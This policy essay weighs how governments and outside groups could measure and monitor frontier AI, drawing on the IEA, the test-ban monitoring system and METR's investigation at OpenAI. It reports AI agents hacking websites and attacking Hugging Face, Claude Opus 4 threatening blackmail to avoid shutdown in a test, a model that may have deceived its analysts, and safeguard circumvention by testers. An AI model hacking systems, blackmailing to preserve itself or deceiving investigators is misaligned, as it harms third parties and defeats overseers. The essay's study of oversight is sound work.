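The International Energy Agency (IEA), which has no connection with the American EIA, is an example of a stronger arrangement. Sixteen countries, most of them oil importers, founded it in 1974 after the Arab embargo. Members must hold emergency stocks, now equal to 90 days of net imports, and the founding agreement set out how they would share oil if supplies fell by 7 per cent. Members needed reliable figures to run this scheme, so the agreement also required them to supply data.

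A refinery reports to its own government, which has the legal power to demand the figures. Each month, the government sends the International Energy Agency (IEA) national totals for production, trade, refining and stocks on a standard questionnaire. IEA staff compare the countries' answers. If Norway reports shipping 500,000 barrels a day to Germany and Germany reports receiving 450,000, the staff can ask both countries why. The IEA then publishes figures that every member can use, and no company has to reveal its own numbers to a foreign rival.

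This worked because the members feared the same shortage and each could benefit from the others' figures. They could also compel their own companies to answer, and they all used the same units.

Of what shared AI monitoring needs, only a unit for measuring compute is close to ready. The EU can ask developers for a model's training compute, but the United States has had no comparable reporting requirement since Trump revoked Biden's executive order. If the United States hosted three-quarters of frontier compute and stayed out, all other countries together could report only a quarter. The United States also has no obvious reason, comparable to an oil shortage, to want Kenya's data.

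### How the test-ban system shares sensor data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force, because nine countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, are not parties. Its monitoring system operates anyway and costs about $130 million a year. Signatories share this cost roughly according to the size of their economies. At the UN's lowest rate of 0.001 per cent, a very poor country would pay about $1,300.

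The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization collects readings from more than 300 stations around the world, which detect shock waves in the ground, record sound in the oceans and the air, or sample the air for radioactive material. Its centre in Vienna produces a first automatic list of events within about two hours. Any country that has signed the treaty can get the lists and the raw readings, and the organisation trains national experts to use them. Governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test, so a small country can form its own view instead of accepting a larger one's.

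North Korea never signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it could not stop the shock waves from its first nuclear test, in October 2006, from crossing its border. More than 20 stations in the treaty's monitoring system recorded the tremor, although the system was only about half built. A station in northern Canada later detected traces of radioactive xenon.

A host country can still switch off its own stations. In August 2019, days after an explosion at a Russian missile range, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data. Russia said sending data was voluntary until the treaty takes effect. Stations in other countries kept working.

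Unlike a nuclear test, a training run sends out no signal that a foreign station can detect, and satellite images of a data centre can't show how capable a model is. Open-weight models are the closest equivalent to such a signal, because once a developer has released one, no government can stop others from testing it.

### Why host states hold back

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) advises the British and American institutes on what to share with the rest of the network. Thurnherr suggests sharing test standards, software and definitions of incidents by default, and deciding case by case whether to share results for released models. Results for unreleased models would normally stay within small groups of trusted allies. Companies may stop giving the institutes access if company secrets spread. A leaked method for bringing out a model's dangerous abilities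 could also help a criminal bring them out.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a test in a given year, the risk is 2 per cent with one recipient and about 17 per cent with nine. Canada's institute accepts some secrecy for similar reasons. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to publish their methods and uncertainties but withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

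Kenya would therefore hear about the most dangerous capabilities last. A host could reduce the delay by sharing a test's result but not the test itself, for example that a new model can finish a 20-hour network attack. That would be enough for a central bank to bring forward its security work, although Kenyan officials would have to take the result on trust.

### Free-riding and shared mistakes

Writing and timing a good set of tasks costs AISI the same whether two countries or 50 use the results, so the other 49 may prefer to wait for the results. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the network grow into an international AI agency that monitors national rules. Only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips, which would give them a strong incentive to take part. The plan depends on a few allied countries keeping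 control of the chip supply. It would also put less pressure on Kenya, which buys few such chips, than on a country that wants to train its own models.

Free-riding matters less for information than for oil, because one country's use of a test result doesn't leave less for others. The main loss is the work that free-riders could have contributed. Kenya's scam tasks covered risks that richer members might have overlooked, and other small countries could do the same.

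If most countries rely on one institute, they also share its errors. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture". The IEA has made a large error of this kind. In February 2022 it raised its estimate of world oil demand by almost 800,000 barrels a day, largely because it had underestimated petrochemical use in China and Saudi Arabia for years. Neither country is a member, so they don't have to supply the data that members do.

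Repeating tests is a fairly cheap safeguard. In the language test, Australia and Japan ran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts themselves to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. The network could ask a second member to repeat any test whose results governments plan to use in policy.

### Regional institutes and open-weight models

Neighbouring countries could fund an institute together. The EU's AI Office already works for 27 member states. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the Office was one of three network members to run the cyber tests on agents. If ten African countries split the cost of an institute equally, and its annual budget matched the American centre's $10 million, each would pay $1 million a year.

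Countries that share an institute could choose tests that suit their region, such as tests on scams in Kiswahili. The smaller countries would still depend on whichever one hosted the institute. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a shared test have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They also want international bodies to fund African institutions for several years at a time, because the 12 African projects they studied all ran on short-term support, such as grants or credits.

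A country can also test open-weight models itself. AISI found that a leading open model of mid-2026 was four to seven months behind closed models on cyber skills. If time horizons double every four months, a test of that open model would understate the closed models' horizon by a factor of two to 3.4. That error is large but smaller than the eightfold one from a year-old assessment, and the country would have produced the figure itself. The test still wouldn't have warned the country of Claude Mythos Preview, which the open model didn't match.

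Computing costs need not rule this out. Adan and colleagues describe a study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation that works on speech recognition. The study used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost $40 at $2 an hour. Testing a large model on long agent tasks would take far more computing, but staff would probably still cost more, as they do at AISI.

### The US-China channel

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and start an AI dialogue. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the channel should let each government quickly alert the other when one of its own country's models causes a serious incident. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The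 Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China also promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

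Even a working channel would carry warnings rather than regular measurements, and each side would decide what to report. Bessent had also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That exchange could be more useful for monitoring than the channel, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese and common tests would make their models easier to compare.

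A channel between the United States and China would benefit other countries only if Washington or Beijing passed the information on. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government data portal. Australia belongs to the network and has agreements with Britain and Canada, but it would not have received a warning through a US-China channel.

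## The arguments for state capacity and for outside groups

A government that doesn't want to wait for warnings from abroad has to decide how much of the measuring to do itself. Supporters of state capacity usually cite access to data, accountability or continuity. Supporters of outside groups cite skill and speed, political independence or openness. Many want some of both. Whittlestone and Clark wanted the state to play a strong role but also to pay outsiders for part of the work. In 2025 METR, an outside group, asked the US government to make frequent national measurement of automated research a top priority for federal statistics, for example by adding questions to the Census Bureau's business survey.

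### Access

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a state that wants to slow or steer AI must be able to monitor training within its borders. The case for giving this job to the state goes as follows:

1. Some figures that governments need exist only in developers' records, such as the training compute of an unreleased model. Outsiders can estimate some of them, but a regulator can't tell from an estimate of 0.8 to 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP whether a threshold of 10^26 applies.
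2. Developers won't always share these records voluntarily. They do share some: for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models. But any of them could have refused.
3. Only a state can compel all of them. An insurer or a large customer can demand an audit as a condition of doing business, but it gets the results for its own use, and the developer can look for another customer.
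4. A government that needs the figures therefore has to collect them itself or use its powers on behalf of someone else who will.

Barnett accepts that governments need less monitoring if they settle for less certainty, for example by relying mainly on legal liability.

A company that refuses to cooperate after a serious incident poses a problem for both outside groups and regulators. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR to investigate. If it had refused, METR would have had little beyond Hugging Face's own account. A regulator with subpoena power could have demanded the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR eventually saw, but many run to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million each, reading them all at 20,000 tokens an hour would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work for one person. Investigators would need AI tools and people who can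 tell when those tools are wrong.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. METR couldn't do that with the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A law would have to make developers preserve such models and let investigators run them, since a demand for documents wouldn't have given METR a model to run.

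### Accountability

Fist and colleagues write that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate a shift of resources if automated AI research becomes dangerous. Applied to measurement, the argument is:

1. Governments use figures on AI to impose costs. A company that crosses a compute threshold, for instance, has to write reports and may face fines.
2. People who bear those costs should be able to challenge the figures. They can already challenge METR's, since much of its data is public, but METR has no legal duty to answer. American agencies do: under the Information Quality Act, people affected by an agency's published information can formally ask for a correction.
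3. A public body answers for its figures to legislators and courts, while a nonprofit answers mainly to its board and donors. Critics can reply that a minister is responsible for a decision whoever did the measuring. But if her staff can't tell a good estimate from a bad one, she can do little except trust the supplier.
4. Public decisions should therefore rest on figures that a public body has produced, or at least checked.

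The argument is weakest when a government wants a reassuring number. Suppose ministers have promised voters that AI is advancing slowly, and an official has to report the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's own calculations range from about five to 12 hours, depending on the tasks and the adjustment for noise, so ministers could ask for the lowest figure without anyone having to invent one. They could also withhold the result, as the US administration reportedly did with CAISI's work.

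A measurement body that answers to ministers who want a low number would find it hard to resist their pressure. AISI is in this position because it is part of Britain's technology department. The UK Statistics Authority, by contrast, reports directly to Parliament, and its chair can publicly criticise a minister who misuses a figure. An AI measurement office with the same status would still be accountable to Parliament, but ministers who wanted a low number wouldn't manage it.

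### Continuity

Whittlestone and Clark's warning that projects at private institutions may be short-lived leads to a third argument:

1. Officials need several years of comparable figures to see whether progress has sped up. AI tests often wear out sooner than that, but an organisation that still exists can run the old and new tests on the same models and join the results.
2. Grants end, as forecasters learned when Coefficient Giving decided to close its Forecasting Fund. A donor could provide an endowment instead, but a group that spends 4 per cent of its endowment each year needs $125 million to support a budget of $5 million.
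3. A government can commit itself for longer, by writing a series into law. Legislators still have to fund it every year, though, and EIA no longer collects energy companies' financial results, despite its legal mandate. The law mainly makes it harder to end a series without anyone noticing.
4. A series that public decisions depend on should therefore belong to a public body.

If a donor withdrew from an outside group in the same year that a new government closed its testing institute, other people could continue only the work they had the materials for. METR and AISI keep many of their tests secret, but they could deposit copies with a trusted institution in another country. That would cost little, though whoever took over the tests would need time to learn how to use them.

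### Skill and speed

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, describes the civil service's hiring problems in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He wants governments to build more capacity, but supporters of outside groups can use the same evidence:

1. Measuring frontier AI takes people whom AI companies also want to hire. Even these specialists can't yet do all of it well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.
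2. Governments struggle to recruit and keep them. Wallich mentions pay, rigid promotion rules and security clearances that can exclude experts who haven't lived in Britain for long. Even name-blind recruitment can make it harder to spot someone with a rare skill. AISI avoided some of these problems by piloting "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster while keeping interviews and oversight.
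3. Outside groups can start sooner. METR's people arrived at OpenAI on 29 July 2026, the day the two sides agreed on the questions, and published their report on 26 August. EIA normally has to allow at least 90 days for public comments before it sends out a new survey. The comparison flatters METR, however, because OpenAI had agreed to the investigation, while EIA wants answers from 1,400 respondents.
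4. Governments should therefore leave the technical work to outside groups.

AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release by Moonshot AI. The sudden release of a powerful foreign model is a case where outside groups should have the advantage, if the argument is right. Government testers can evidently be fast too, once they have the staff and don't need a company's permission. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to ordinary civil service rules than to state testing.

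Outside groups may not have many people to spare either. METR had 20 employees in 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. If a government gave METR all of its testing work, METR would have to recruit from the same small pool as AISI.

### Political independence

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral organisation should develop tests of AI, TIME reports. She wanted distance from AI companies. The same reasoning applies to politicians:

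1. Someone who gains from a particular figure shouldn't control it.
2. Governments can gain from figures on AI. They may want to attract investment, look strong beside a rival country or justify a policy they have already chosen. Some publish awkward results anyway, as AISI did when it got around the safeguards of every system it tested.
3. Outside groups don't share these interests. They have others, including a need to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. METR admits in its report on the OpenAI incident that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions.
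4. Outside groups should therefore produce the figures that politicians have most reason to distort.

METR has also criticised a company it depends on. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's finding on its model's ability to automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

The hard case is a donor that wants an alarming number. Suppose a foundation pays researchers to find out whether a model will blackmail someone, and the model does so in 2 per cent of attempts. Researchers who try 100 times have an 87 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If they describe one such attempt and leave out the other 99, their report could mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true.

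A real dispute of this kind began in 2025, when researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails and Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal his affair if he shut it down. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that most press coverage failed to stress how hard the researchers had tried to produce blackmail. The study's lead author defended it in June, saying that a shocking demonstration was a good way to teach people about the risks. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, later alleged that such evaluations were designed to attract headlines.

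AISI, a government institute, had by then published a more useful criticism of research on scheming, which means an AI model secretly working against its developers or users. It argued that many tests for scheming relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. A competent body could criticise a donor's favourite result in the same way, provided it doesn't need the donor's money.

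### Openness

Sarma and colleagues want several kinds of institution to be able to check influential forecasting models, which they can do only if they can see how the models work. The argument for outside groups adds a claim about who publishes more:

1. People can check a figure if its method and data are public. They also need the skill and a reason to bother, but AISI's recalculation of METR's doubling time shows that some do.
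2. Outside groups publish more of both than governments do. That is true of METR compared with CAISI in late 2026. It isn't true in general: NIST published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis on facial recognition, and EIA releases tables every week.
3. Outside groups' figures are therefore easier to trust.

The second premise is about particular organisations and their rules. Senator Budd was defending a government body, CAISI, and he wanted it to publish as much as possible for similar reasons.

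Outside groups lose part of this advantage when they work with private evidence. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR gave OpenAI a confidential report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and METR paraphrased some of the others. Readers can't compare a paraphrase with the original, so they have to trust METR much as they would have to trust a government investigator.

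### What each option costs

Outside groups look cheap beside a large testing institute:

| Organisation or project | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| CAISI, the American testing centre | $10 million a year |
| AISI | $80 million a year |
| EIA, with all its surveys and forecasts | $135 million in 2024 |
| Epoch AI | $6 million a year from its main donor, before the grant of October 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $3.4 million a year from its main grants of 2025 |
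| METR's investigation at OpenAI | $400,000 in free computing, plus staff time |

However, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute don't build simulated company networks or run large studies of laboratory skills. It would be fairer to compare what each organization would charge for the same series, but no government has published such bids.

The Institute for Progress wants the American centre to have at least $84 million a year, and earlier proposed a staff of 184. Together, those figures come to about $457,000 per employee, including computing and all other expenses. At that rate, the centre's current $10 million would pay for 22 people. Fist and colleagues note that the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million, so not everyone who supports a larger budget wants more regulation.

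METR's low costs partly depend on help from the company it investigated. OpenAI provided the computing, and nine of its researchers answered questions. If the American centre had paid $400,000 for the same computing, six days of work would have used 4 per cent of its annual budget.

A survey costs less because the companies do most of the measuring. If a statistical agency needed ten people at $200,000 each to run a quarterly survey of compute, it would spend $2 million a year, a fortieth of AISI's budget. But the survey wouldn't show what models can do, so a government that wanted both compute and capability figures would still need testers.

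### Combining the two

Governments can combine their legal powers with outsiders' skills. Whether this produces public knowledge depends especially on who controls access to the data and who may publish.

| Arrangement | Who controls access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned series | The data's owner, unless the state uses its legal powers | Whoever the contract names |
| Expert on secondment to an agency | The agency | The agency |
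| Registered auditor | The company, within limits set by law | Whoever the law or contract names |
| Researcher with secure access | The statistical agency | The researcher, after a confidentiality check |
| Embedded evaluator | The AI developer | The evaluator, subject to the developer's redactions |

The US Federal Reserve commissions a series of this kind, the Survey of Consumer Finances. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviews American families about their wealth and debts, and the Federal Reserve publishes the results. A government could pay METR to run a fixed set of tests every quarter. The contract should give the state a copy of the tasks, so that another contractor could take over, and set the publication dates in advance, so that neither side could withhold unwelcome results. The contract wouldn't give METR access to unreleased models, which would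 require the developers' consent or a law.

Secondments bring outside experts into government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension of another two. A tester on secondment can see what other agency staff see, but needs the agency's permission to publish it. IFP wants to place CAISI's staff inside AI companies, where they would learn about internal projects much earlier than someone who tests finished models, though they might also come to share the companies' view of the risks.

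Whittlestone and Clark also mention the option of using organisations with close ties to government, such as Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the American nonprofit MITRE. These can build expertise over decades without belonging to a ministry.

Secure data access would help most with compute figures. The US Census Bureau already lets approved researchers work with companies' individual answers in secure research centres, where staff check every table before it leaves the centre. With only five or ten AI developers in the data, staff would have to block many tables, but researchers could still test whether the agency had calculated its growth rate correctly.

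The EU goes further with large social media platforms. Its Digital Services Act lets a national regulator approve independent researchers and require a platform to give them data, and the researchers must promise to make their results available to the public for free. A similar rule for AI developers would answer the argument from access without making the state do the research. Access to the most sensitive data might have to be limited to smaller groups of vetted researchers, and the regulator would need a way to settle disputes over trade secrets.

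### Auditors and embedded evaluators

California will have a register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 also provides for audits. An auditor on a public register has met some standard, but the law would have to separately grant her the rights to see training logs and publish her findings. A federal law might also replace the state rules. Anthropic (2026) lists the licensing of evaluators among the few functions where it thinks federal law could displace state law.

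Companies can also invite outsiders in. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reports that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication.

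Anthropic told Reuters that reviewers it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from firms it is working with for the first time. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter with stricter minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

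Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. But Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The researchers argue in their letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet.

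METR also has a team of six with employee-level access at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners, who rotate. METR also lacks the legal powers of bank examiners and depends on Anthropic's permission for its access.

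OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run.
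- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This restriction protects readers from rumours but can let OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report.

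Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The evaluators can't use OpenAI's internal chat system, for example, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Employees may also hesitate to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

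These are one-off projects, so they won't show a trend unless the companies renew them and the evaluators repeat the same measurements. METR designed its Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically and to cover whole companies instead of single models. Each company approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. A government could pay for such a report every year and require companies to take part.

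### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment apart from the free computing. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. METR couldn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

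OpenAI also selected the data. METR first received about 285 transcripts and reported that they were incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a broader, overlapping set of 1,196, and METR estimates that it ended up with just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. It checked this by looking for the transcripts that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages. METR expanded and revised its report considerably because of the extra data, which suggests that two days and the first set of transcripts would have been a poor basis for public conclusions.

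METR used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that the analysis often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception. An investigator with legal powers could reduce this problem by having another company's model repeat the analysis, if the law allowed the investigator to share the transcripts.

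OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. It stated on the first page that, apart from the redactions it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, so readers can at least see how much the company's secrecy affected the findings.

A commenter on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called these terms too restrictive and wanted investigators to have access like the National Transportation Safety Board's, required by law if necessary. When an American airliner crashes, the board can demand records and testimony. Because the manufacturer and the airline know the aircraft best, the board lets them help establish the facts, but it keeps them out of the analysis. An AI investigation board could hire METR's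 staff as advisers under the same rules. OpenAI's researchers could still explain how they assembled the data, but the company would no longer choose the questions or edit the report.
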